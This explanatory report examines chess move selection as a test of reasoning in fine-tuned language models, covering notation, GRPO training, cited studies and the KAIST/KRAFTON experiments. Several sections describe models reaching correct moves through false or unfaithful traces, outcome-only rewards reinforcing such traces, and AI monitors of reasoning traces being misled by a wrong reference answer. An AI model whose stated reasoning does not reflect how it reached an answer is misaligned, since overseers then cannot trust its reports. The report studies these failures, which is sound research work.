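# Chess move selection as a test of reasoning in fine-tuned language models, and what the final move can and cannot show

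## How a language model is asked for a chess move, and why researchers use the task

In chess move selection, a language model receives a description of a chess position and returns a move for the side whose turn it is. Most models first write text, called the trace, in which they name candidate moves, follow the likely replies and compare the outcomes. In some experiments the trace is only a sequence of moves. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups fine-tuned general-purpose language models (trained them further) on chess and compared the resulting traces and moves to learn how this training affects reasoning. They chose chess largely because software can check the move and much of the trace. Chess programs called engines, such as Stockfish, judge positions far more reliably than any person or language model.

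In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) trace interest in how a player arrives at a move to two much older traditions. In psychology, de Groot studied how players perceive a position, come up with candidate moves and analyse them. In computing, Claude Shannon in 1950 divided the choice of a move into searching ahead and evaluating the positions the search reaches.

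### One position in three notations

A chessboard has eight columns, lettered a to h, and eight rows, numbered 1 to 8, so every square has a name such as a1. In the position below, capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's (K for king, R for rook, P for pawn), and dots mark empty squares. It is White's turn.

```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
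5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  R . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) packs the same position into one line:

`6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/R5K1 w - - 0 1`

The code runs from row 8 down to row 1, with a slash between rows and digits for runs of empty squares, so "6k1" means six empty squares, the black king, and one more empty square. The "w" means it is White's turn. The first dash means neither side can still castle (move the king and a rook together), and the second means no pawn can be captured en passant, a special capture available for only one turn. The last two numbers are the count of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move and the number of the current move.

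White has twenty legal moves here:

`a1a2 a1a3 a1a4 a1a5 a1a6 a1a7 a1a8 a1b1 a1c1 a1d1 a1e1 a1f1 g1f1 g1h1 f2f3 f2f4 g2g3 g2g4 h2h3 h2h4`

The list uses UCI notation, named after the Universal Chess Interface, in which a move is its start square followed by its end square. The best of the twenty is a1a8. From a8 the rook attacks all of row 8, and Black's own pawns stop the king from leaving that row, so the move is checkmate. In standard algebraic notation (SAN), which people use in books and newspapers, the same move is Ra8#, with a letter for the piece, the square it goes to, and a sign for checkmate. The string a1h1 has the same form as a1a8, but it is illegal because White's own king stands in the rook's way, so a model can tell the two apart only if it keeps track of the pieces.

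Some errors come from the notation. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, chose UCI because SAN has intricacies that could cause a model to make mistakes, even though SAN may be more common in training text. They also tried giving the board in FEN and as a drawn grid much like the one above, found similar scores, and chose the grid after reading the outputs. FEN also does not record earlier positions, which matter because repetition can produce a draw. Some researchers therefore add a list of recent moves to the prompt.

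### What an engine returns

An engine searches possible continuations and returns a score and a line of play. The score is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +150 means an advantage of about a pawn and a half. The line of play, or principal variation, is the best sequence of moves the engine found for both sides. When the search finds a forced checkmate, the engine reports the number of moves to mate instead of centipawns. For the position above, it would report mate in one, with a1a8 as the whole principal variation.

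Researchers often convert centipawns into an expected win rate, because losing a pawn matters far more in a level position than when a player is ten pawns ahead. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) counts a move as a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by 10% or more compared with Stockfish's choice.

Many of the test positions come from Lichess, an online chess site that publishes 6,057,356 puzzles. A puzzle is a position from a real game with a short forced solution. Each record gives the position before the opponent's last move, then that move, then the solution. In one sample record the moves are `b8c7 e1a5 b7b6 f1d1`. After Black's king moves to c7, the solver has to find the bishop move to a5, which attacks the king and clears the way for White's rook on f1 to attack a black rook on d1. Black blocks the attack on the king,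 and White takes the rook. Each of the solver's moves must be an "only move", meaning that any alternative would leave the solver considerably worse off (Lichess makes an exception for mates in one, where any checkmate is accepted). Lichess treats each attempt as a rated game between the person and the puzzle, so puzzles have ratings on the same kind of scale as players. The sample puzzle is easy, with a rating of 998. On such scales, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three out of every four points.

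### From free choice to a choice between two

Researchers ask for the move in several ways, some much harder than others. The table shows how often a blind guess would find the checkmate in the example position. For free choice, a guess can be any pair of different squares.

| Format | What the prompt contains | Chance of guessing a1a8 |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | The position only | 1 in 4,032 |
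| All legal moves | The position and the twenty legal moves | 1 in 20 |
| Five candidates | The position and five moves | 1 in 5 |
| Two candidates | The position and two moves | 1 in 2 |

Letting the model choose any move is closest to real play. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has language models play whole games against each other on the Kaggle platform. At each turn, a model receives the FEN and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and answers in SAN. After an illegal move, it is told only that the move was invalid. It has three retries, and a fourth failure loses the game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses single positions instead. The model receives a FEN and submits a four-character move, which must match the answer key exactly.

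Listing all the legal moves in the prompt removes most of the need to know the rules. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without this list, and supplied it to the large majority because those models could not play effectively without it. Several still produced illegal moves when given the list, which suggests trouble following instructions as much as trouble with chess.

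The five-candidate format comes from Dionisopoulos and colleagues, who ask for the best of five moves and, as a separate task, for the worst. They pick the candidates so that an engine's score for the right answer is clearly separated from its scores for the other four. In another task, the model lists every legal move of one piece instead of choosing a move. The score is the number of correct moves listed divided by the number of different moves across the model's list and the true list. In the example position the rook has twelve legal moves, so a model that listed eleven of them and one illegal move would score 11/13, or about 0.85.

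The easiest form of the task is a choice between two moves. Wang and colleagues used it in 2025 to test a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Liu and colleagues object that it is considerably easier than actual play. The objection seems right, because the model is given a good candidate move instead of having to find one, and random guessing would be correct half the time on average.

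Studies also score moves differently. Epoch AI credits only one move. Liu and colleagues also report how often the model's move is among the engine's top three. For free choice, Dionisopoulos and colleagues rank all legal moves and give 1 to the best, 0 to the worst and values in between to the rest. Ranks don't show how much better one move is than the next. In the example position, the second-best move would score about 0.95, although it does not end the game. Percentages from two studies are therefore rarely comparable unless both the format and the scoring match.

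### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. For each example, the training program shows the model a position and the desired output. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens of the desired output more probable. The desired output may be a single move, a line of several moves or a page of prose, and much of the research on chess traces involves varying this output.

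In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own trace and move, so training requires no example outputs. A scoring program assigns the result a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. A reward that depends only on the final move is an outcome-only reward. Under process supervision, training also rewards or corrects the steps that lead up to the move.

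Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024, is a common form of RL for language models. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect and then compare each output with the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares the model's outputs with one another:

1. The model writes a group of G outputs for the same position.
2. The scoring program gives each output a reward, r₁ to r_G.
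3. The training program works out an advantage for each output, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. It raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative one, within a limit on how far one update can go.

The advantage of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

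where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose a model writes four outputs for the example position, with a reward of 1 for a1a8 and 0 for anything else.

| Output | Main claim in the trace | Move | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black's pawns shut in their own king | a1a8 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | The rook captures a queen on a8 | a1a8 | 1 | +1 |
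| 3 | White's king needs an escape square | h2h3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | The rook should go to h1 | a1h1 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are plus and minus 1. There is no queen on a8, but training reinforces the second trace as strongly as the first because the reward does not depend on the text. If only the first output had found the move, its advantage would have been about 1.73 and that of each of the other three about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

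If all four outputs had failed, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the position. This is one reason to run SFT before RL. Dionisopoulos and colleagues did so because their starting model was too weak at chess to begin with RL. For the RL stage they used Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits both the division by the standard deviation and a correction for output length. Liu and colleagues also started with SFT, running two rounds before GRPO, with rewards from Stockfish's analysis.

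### Why chess, and at what cost

Researchers use chess largely for practical reasons. Both players see the whole board, so hidden information can't explain a false statement in a trace, as it might in poker. The rules are exact, and a short program can apply them. Tests also take little work to build and run. Epoch AI generates its positions by program, gets about one usable position from every five simulated games, and usually needs only one model call per puzzle. Besides the puzzles, Lichess offers 394,669,566 positions with Stockfish evaluations. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, note that chess allows a wide range of skill levels, so researchers can test weak and strong models in the same domain.

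The task is also useful because it is hard, since training can change little on a task that models already do well. When Epoch AI published its puzzles in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of them. Five human players each tried a sample of twenty, and the top two got 75% right.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues add that chess makes the effect of new fine-tuning data easier to isolate. Developers have spent years building good training data for mathematics and programming, so a model has already had a great deal of targeted practice in those subjects before a fine-tuning experiment begins. Chess data exists in bulk, but developers rarely emphasise it in general training. However, Ciancarini and Pareschi stress that opening theory, annotated games and tactical positions are abundant in public text, which makes standard chess "unusually vulnerable" to confusion between skill and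 memory. Liu and colleagues regard the danger as close to nil, given some 10⁴⁷ possible positions. That number is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because games share their openings and tactical patterns recur in positions that differ in every other detail. Epoch AI plays the first six moves of each game at random, which at least removes memorised openings.

The engine's evaluations are also an imperfect answer key. A sample record from Lichess has three Stockfish evaluations of one position at different search depths (roughly, how many half-moves ahead the engine looks). At depth 31, the engine put White 1.90 pawns ahead and ranked the pawn move h5h6 first, with the bishop move g2e4 only 0.04 pawns behind. It ranked g2e4 first at depth 34, scoring it at 2.92 pawns, and again at depth 36, at 3.11. A researcher using the depth 31 result as the answer key would have marked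 the better move wrong. Lichess collects these evaluations from users' browsers, which run different versions of Stockfish, so depth may not account for the whole difference.

Often a position has no single right move. Bhaskar and colleagues easily collected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves came within 3% of the best win rate. A test that accepts only one move would reject at least four good ones in each of these positions. Puzzle collections avoid this problem by keeping only positions with one clearly best move, but as a result they test sharp tactics rather than the quieter decisions that make up most of a game.

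It is unclear how much a result in chess shows about other abilities. Liu and colleagues report that their chess-trained model also improved in programming, mathematics and logic, and they suggest that strategic skills may carry over. But their supervised fine-tuning data came partly from games played by other language models, so practice at writing orderly reasoning might explain some of the gain without any chess skill having transferred. Transfer is uneven even within chess. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* examines a 270-million-parameter network that learned standard chess by imitating games. In unfamiliar positions and rule variants, the network still almost always made legal moves, but the quality of its choices declined more. Epoch AI considers the broader significance of chess low, but values the puzzles as an inexpensive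 test of planning and spatial reasoning.

The ease of checking moves has also shaped what researchers study. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of related publications from 2023 to 2026 on strategic reasoning in chess, covering humans, engines and language models. Of these, 63 involved choosing a move, 17 involved longer-term planning and nine involved explanation. Only five assessed faithfulness, meaning whether a stated explanation reflects what produced the move. Of the 28 groups that dealt with language models, 18 tested legality or the tracking of the board, 16 tested move quality and four tested faithfulness. No second coder independently classified the whole set, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but the imbalance is far too large to be explained by coding decisions.

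### The level of play in late 2026

In 2025 Liu and colleagues found no language model that could beat Maia-1100, an engine built to play like a human amateur, but that result is now out of date. In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings on the Lichess scale from 32 games per model against engines of varying strength. Among general-purpose models, they rated Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071. For comparison, Maia-1100 is rated about 1600 on human chess sites, and the median grandmaster is rated 2730. On 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini's first move avoided a mistake 89.0% of the time and Sol's 86.8%, but only 63.0% and 61.5% of the lines they predicted contained no mistakes. Specialised models varied much more in strength. Bhaskar and colleagues' own system, Queen, reached 2697 with about 4 billion parameters, though it uses a built-in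 chess network. C1-4B, a fine-tuned model of similar size with no such network, lost all 32 games.

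## What a correct move shows about the reasoning behind it

A model that answers a1a8 in the example position has found the checkmate, but its trace may be false or may have had no influence on the choice. Each row of the table covers one of five distinct properties and gives an invented trace for this position that lacks it.

| Property | What it requires | Trace that fails | Final move |
|---|---|---|---|
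| Legality | The rules allow the move | "Black's pawns shut in the king, so a rook on row 8 gives mate." | a1b8 |
| Move accuracy | The move is the reference move | "White is a rook ahead and no pawn blocks the d column, so the rook goes there." | a1d1 |
| Step accuracy | The claims in the trace are true of the position | "Black's knight on h5 is too far away to help, so the rook mates on a8." | a1a8 |
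| Consistency | The final move is the one the trace argues for | "Black's pawns shut in the king, so the rook mates on a8." | h2h3 |
| Faithfulness | The trace reflects what produced the move | "I compared all twenty legal moves, and only a1a8 gives mate." | a1a8 |

For the faithfulness example, suppose the model recognised a familiar pattern at once and never compared the moves. Everything it wrote about the position is true, but its account of how it chose the move is wrong.

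An illegal move cannot be the reference move, so a failure of legality is always a failure of move accuracy too. Step accuracy, consistency and faithfulness are more independent. Any one of them can hold without the other two, even when the model plays a1a8:

- **Only step accuracy.** The trace reads "White's king cannot leave row 1, and h2h3 would give it a way out." Both claims are true, but they favour h2h3, and the model plays a1a8 from a learned association that the trace leaves out.
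- **Only consistency.** The trace recommends a1a8 because of the imaginary knight on h5, and the model plays a1a8. However, it had settled on the move before it wrote anything.
- **Only faithfulness.** The trace reads "Black's knight on h5 threatens my king, so h2h3 looks best, but in positions like this the rook usually goes to a8." There is no knight and the analysis favours h2h3, but the closing remark correctly names the association that produced the move.

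A reader can check whether each step is accurate by looking at the board, and whether the trace is consistent by reading it. Faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model, so researchers test it in other ways, such as changing the trace to see whether the move changes.

Papers use these terms differently. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call reasoning "unfaithful" when it does not match the chosen move, which is a failure of consistency in this report's terms. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) call a step "unfaithful" when the documents in the prompt do not support it, which is closer to a failure of step accuracy. They use "process faithfulness" for the property in the last row of the table.

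### Reaching the right move without sound reasoning

A trace is sound if its claims are true and together give a good reason for the final move. A model can find the right move without a sound trace, most simply by luck, and its odds are often better than a blind guess would give. In the example position, the correct move, a1a8, is the only one that gives check, so a model that always prefers checks will find it.

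A model given a list of candidate moves can also reach the correct one by elimination. Suppose it sees five candidates and rejects three because each loses a piece at once. It can then guess between the remaining two with an even chance of being right, without working out why the correct move works.

A memorized pattern is more reliable than a guess. Chess books often show a rook mating a king trapped behind its own pawns, and a model can learn to associate that arrangement with a rook move to the last row. The pattern can fail when a detail changes. If a black bishop on b7 guards the square where the rook lands, the move loses the rook, but a model that relies on the pattern may still play it.

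A network can also predict good moves directly across all kinds of positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess, which gave about 15.3 billion scores. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to predict a move's score from the position. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted score. It writes no steps and does not search through the opponent's replies. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, with a puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the solution. Memory of exact positions cannot explain this result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

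The network's Lichess rating in blitz (fast games) is 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons but leave the question open. First, people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and the network is bad at finishing games it has won. Every forced mate has the same score of 100%, so the network can drift from one winning plan to another. Second, few people on Lichess play against programs, so the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable. Third, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network was also rated 2299 in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, but they used the Lichess result to set the tournament's rating scale, so this is not independent confirmation.

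"No search" is not quite accurate for these games, because when the network rated its top five moves above 99%, the researchers checked with Stockfish and let it choose among them. The network may also do something like looking ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer could spread repeated computation across its layers, and in their tests extra depth helped up to about 16 layers. The result therefore shows that strong moves don't require written reasoning, but not that they require no reasoning at all. This finding also doesn't depend on one system, since Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the searchless network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) plays better than theirs at a similar size.

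Language models can do this too. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of the same puzzles when given the record of the game so far, and Dionisopoulos and colleagues point out that it predicts the next move without any written reasoning. A newer model that writes out an analysis first may have a similar ability to find the move without it, so the analysis might contribute little to the move it chooses.

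### Sound traces that end in a rejected move

A model can also reason correctly and be marked wrong. If the example position had a second white rook on b1, b1b8 would be checkmate, just as a1a8 is. A model that chose b1b8 and explained it perfectly would still score zero if the answer key listed only a1a8. Ruoss and colleagues broke ties between equally good moves arbitrarily and treated all forced mates as equal, so their key could list the first move of a mate in five when a model's trace gives a mate in three.

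The answer key is sometimes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Chess answer keys made by engines can also be wrong, as the Lichess record with three search depths showed.

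A model can also reason correctly and then misstate its conclusion. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 logic problems that required applying an operator such as AND seven times in a row. It got 31 of 450 problems wrong, and in all 31 cases every written step was correct. When the researchers showed it the same traces in new conversations and asked what the last step had computed, it gave the right value every time. Someone who looked only at the answers would have attributed these errors to bad logic.

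### How much a correct move should change the estimate

The value of a correct move as evidence depends on how often unsound traces reach it too. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, α the chance that a sound trace ends in the right move, and β the chance that an unsound one does. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{p\,\alpha}{p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 traces are sound and that 90% of sound traces end in the right move, which gives 36 correct moves. If the 60 unsound traces each end in a random choice among 27 legal moves (Ruoss and colleagues put the average at roughly 30), about two of them are also correct. About 36 of the 38 correct moves, or 94%, then come with a sound trace. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

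| How unsound traces arrive at a move | β | Probability of soundness after a correct move | After a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess among 27 legal moves | 4% | 94% | 6% |
| Guess among five candidates | 20% | 75% | 8% |
| Guess between two candidates | 50% | 55% | 12% |
| Pattern memory | 45% | 57% | 11% |
| Direct prediction, at GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's puzzle score | 66.5% | 47% | 17% |
| Direct prediction, at the 270-million-parameter network's puzzle score | 95.4% | 39% | 59% |

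Letting a model choose any legal move guards against blind guessing far better than offering it two moves. Most of that advantage disappears if the model relies on pattern memory, because a model that remembers the right move doesn't need a short list. If unsound traces give the correct move 45% of the time (β = 45%), a correct move raises the probability that the reasoning is sound only from 40% to 57%. If unsound traces did as well as Ruoss and colleagues' network, they would be right more often than sound ones in this example, so a correct move would slightly lower that probability.

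Testing a model on more positions can rule out guessing, since a model that guesses among 27 moves will get about four positions in 100 right, far below a score of 60. It doesn't rule out pattern memory or direct prediction, which can find the right move in many positions. The calculation also doesn't account for faithfulness, because a model could choose a move by direct prediction and then write a flawless justification that would count as sound.

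### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers outside chess

Researchers have measured some of these quantities in other subjects. Pham and colleagues collected traces from ten models that answered questions about supplied passages, and human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 of the traces. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This figure corresponds to β, the rate at which flawed traces reach the right answer. The share of correct answers that have flawed traces also depends on how common flawed traces are. In the chess example with pattern memory, 43% of correct moves come with an unsound trace. If 90% of traces were sound instead of 40%, with β still at 45%, only about 5% of correct moves would come with an unsound trace.

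The researchers also picked traces on which three AI judges had disagreed, so the 49.5% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Some of the unfaithful steps are fairly harmless. One trace includes the statement that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true but not in the supplied passages. Another contains a misreading of a legal principle about fraud, which the next step corrects.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) measures the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning. This share was between 50% and 69% across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A reasoning trace counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on a quality measure, so the percentages depend partly on that cut-off.

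*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a 4-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome-only reward reached correct answers to math problems through unsound work. The paper sorts 131 flaws into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The type most relevant to chess is the "miracle step", with 21 cases, in which the model writes several disconnected or invalid steps and then suddenly produces the right result. The chess equivalent would be a trace in which the model gets lost in a side line and then gives the winning move.

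To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. In AIME, one of the competitions they used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time. The model evidently had some access to the answer before it wrote anything. They suspect memory from earlier training but stress that their evidence is correlational. Leading models of 2025 had the same problem on 32 questions chosen to provoke it, at rates from 14% for GPT-5 to 48% for o4-mini.

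In Yeadon and colleagues' study, a correct final answer was much stronger evidence of correct reasoning. They had three leading models write numbered solutions to 79 of the physics questions, after removing any that seemed guessable or needed no multi-step reasoning. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but at least one false step. So 84% of the solutions with a correct answer were error-free, compared with 55% of all solutions.

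Most of the 24 errors did not affect the conclusion. Eight were in explorations that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that left the answer unchanged (in one case the same wrong factor appeared twice and cancelled out). Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. Part of one question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "lowers" because the amplitude decreases, which is the wrong quantity. The answer was still correct, because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

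So 24 of 154 correct answers (16%) came with a false step, but only two (1%) came without a valid argument. These counts are somewhat uncertain because the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 traces, and the people and models who labelled the traces knew the right answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss. Still, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning is 16% or 1%, depending on what counts as a flaw. The share probably also depends on the strength of the models. The fine-tuned chess models described so far have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the results for small models may be the better guide to them.

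### The case for scoring only the move

Checking reasoning can take much more work than checking a move against an answer key, which takes almost none. Mang and colleagues estimated that scoring ten solutions step by step with a strong model would take about 200 calls per problem. Programs reduce this work in chess, but somebody still has to extract the claims from the prose.

Graders also agree more often about answers than about reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and a pair of AI models label the traces separately. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether the trace contained an error in 79.3%. When both identified a first false step, they chose the same one only about half the time.

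Checking the answer alone can even find flawed traces better than reading them. On the physics questions, a rule that flags a trace whenever its answer is wrong has a balanced accuracy of 0.888 (the average of the share of flawed traces it catches and the share of clean ones it passes). Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of eight AI monitors that read the traces without the reference answer, scored 0.844. The rule does well because most flawed traces had wrong answers, but it misses all 24 flawed traces with correct answers. Giving the monitors the reference answer didn't help them catch those 24. When the researchers presented a trace's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of flawed traces that the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points. A reviewer who knows the right move may therefore judge the reasoning by whether the move is correct.

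The move is enough for ranking models as players, even if a winning model's explanation is nonsense. The reasoning matters to a student who wants to learn from the explanation, and to a researcher who wants to predict what the model will do when the position changes, for example when there is a bishop on b7.

There is also an argument that rewarding answers improves reasoning by itself. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem about GRPO using the same p, α and β as above. If the group of outputs is large, the expected advantage is

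$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for a sound trace and } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for an unsound one,}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as sound traces are right more often than unsound ones, training favours them on average, even though the reward depends only on the answer. In the chess example with guessing among 27 moves, the advantages are about +1.07 and −0.71. With pattern memory they shrink to +0.56 and −0.37, so the push towards sound reasoning is about half as strong.

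The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it averages over all unsound traces. Any kind of trace that succeeds more often than the group average has a positive expected advantage, even if it is unsound. In the pattern-memory example, the average success rate is 63%. If traces that rely on one particular pattern succeed 80% of the time, their expected advantage is about +0.35, and training will make them more common.

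Experiments support both sides to some extent, since rewarding answers can improve reasoning and still leave much of it unsound. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model rewarded only for its answers with its base model, and counted a mathematical solution only if the answer was right and an AI judge accepted the reasoning. The trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Mang and colleagues found that rewarding the reasoning works better still. With 1,024 attempts per problem, their model rewarded only for answers produced at least one verified solution to 26.7% of the AIME problems, compared with 62.6% for a model rewarded for how well its whole solution scored against a rubric.

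Training on answers alone can also make reasoning worse. When Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way with GRPO, its answers improved, but the share of reasoning steps that an AI judge considered faithful to the documents fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. On the same measure, a 4-billion-parameter model improved slightly and an 8-billion-parameter model declined slightly. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised both answer scores and faithfulness at all three sizes, although one of the judges had also helped label the data used for that reward, which may have inflated the result. In chess, researchers have also found that reasoning became less consistent under an outcome-only reward.

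## Testing whether the model knows the board: the 2025 KAIST and KRAFTON experiments

A trace can only be sound if the model knows where the pieces stand and how they move. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this knowledge separately in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* when their chess models stopped improving. Most of the group worked at KAIST, a university, or KRAFTON, a game company, both in South Korea.

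The KAIST and KRAFTON researchers used GRPO to fine-tune the general-purpose models Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B (3B means 3 billion parameters). They took the training positions from Lichess puzzles rated 200 to 2800 and split each solution into single moves, which gave 19,200 pairs of a position and its correct move. The prompt contained the FEN, all legal moves in SAN, a reminder of how the pieces move, and instructions to compare candidate moves and consider the opponent's replies before answering. Each model went through the positions once, generating eight outputs per position.

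### Rewarding the exact move or any good move

Hwang and colleagues compared two rewards:

$$r_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{a} = a^{*}] \qquad\qquad r_{\text{dense}} = Q(s, \hat{a})$$

Here s is the position, â is the model's move and a\* is the puzzle's solution. The sparse reward is 1 if the two moves match and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is the chance of winning after the model's move, from 0 to 1, as estimated by Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network. Both versions add 0.1 for the correct output format and 0.1 for writing in English.

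Suppose the best move in a position gives a 72% chance of winning and the second-best gives 67%. The second-best move gets 0 under the sparse reward and 0.67 under the dense one. The table shows the effect on training if four outputs all miss the best move. The format and language bonuses are assumed to be equal, so they cancel out.

| Move | Sparse reward | Advantage | Dense reward | Advantage |
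|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best move | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +1.70 |
| Weaker move | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| Poor move | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.72 |
| Poor move | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.72 |

The model learns nothing from this position with the sparse reward, but with the dense reward it learns to prefer the second-best move to the others. Both rewards are outcome-only, because "dense" means that every move gets a graded score, not that every step of the trace does.

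Hwang and colleagues also tried a reward based on a move's rank among the legal moves, which led to similar final accuracy. Liu and colleagues got much worse results from a rank-based reward. Their 8-billion-parameter model chose one of the engine's top three moves in 23.4% of positions before RL, but in only 12.7% after RL with this reward. With a reward that combined format, legality and a bonus for top-three moves, the figure rose to 40.2%. The rank-based run used 10,000 positions instead of 56,000, but less training doesn't explain why the model got worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that ranking every legal move distracts the model from finding the few best ones. When they rewarded only top-three moves, training collapsed.

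### A ceiling of 25–30%

Hwang and colleagues tested their models on Ruoss and colleagues' 10,000 Lichess puzzles, again requiring every move to match the solution. The dense reward generally worked better than the sparse one, which failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Even with the dense reward, accuracy levelled off at around 25–30%. Accuracy on single moves must have been higher, since a model that finds each move half the time would solve about a quarter of two-move puzzles. For comparison, Hwang and colleagues cite 66.5% for models rated 1800, which matches GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's score on these puzzles.

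The models trained with the dense reward also beat versions that had learned through SFT to give the correct move without writing a trace. Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning helps, but richer feedback could explain the gain by itself. The dense reward grades every move the model tries, while SFT trains it only on the correct move.

The sample traces give little sign of useful reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the dense reward, received this position with White to move:

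```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . r . . . p . .
6  . . . . p . p .
5  . . . p Q . . p
4  . . . r . . . P
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P .
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White's queen can take Black's rook on d4 without losing material. The trace refers to White's "two queens" and a rook, though White has one queen and no rook. It groups the capture on d4 with "more defensive moves" and recommends taking the pawn on d5, where Black can capture the queen. The model plays that move, so the trace matches the move even though it misdescribes the board.

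In another sample, Qwen2.5-3B found a checkmate, Qg7#. Its trace puts the black king in the centre, although the king is in the corner, and describes the mating move as a way to "conditional win the game with safe material gain for the black king". The dense reward for this output would be close to the maximum.

The prompt may have revealed this answer, because the list of legal moves marked the mating move with a #. A model could learn to pick that move without using the board position. Hwang and colleagues found that training worked much worse with UCI moves, and they suggest that SAN is more common in the models' pretraining text. Another possible explanation is that UCI, unlike SAN, doesn't mark checks or captures. When the researchers left out the list of legal moves, the models learned nothing meaningful.

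### Adding 1,000 traces from o3

To find out whether the models lacked examples of good reasoning, Hwang and colleagues collected 1,000 traces from OpenAI's o3, a much stronger reasoning model, on positions spread evenly across the difficulty range. Each trace combined a summary of o3's reasoning with its final explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to imitate these traces and then ran RL with the dense reward.

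The traces became much fuller, with material counts, candidate moves and variations, but puzzle accuracy levelled off as before. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than it had without the o3 traces. Qwen2.5-7B learned to write legality checks, but the checks could be wrong. In one sample, it writes that it must check whether White's queen can legally capture a bishop on g2, then labels the move legal, although the queen is on h5 and cannot reach g2 in one move.

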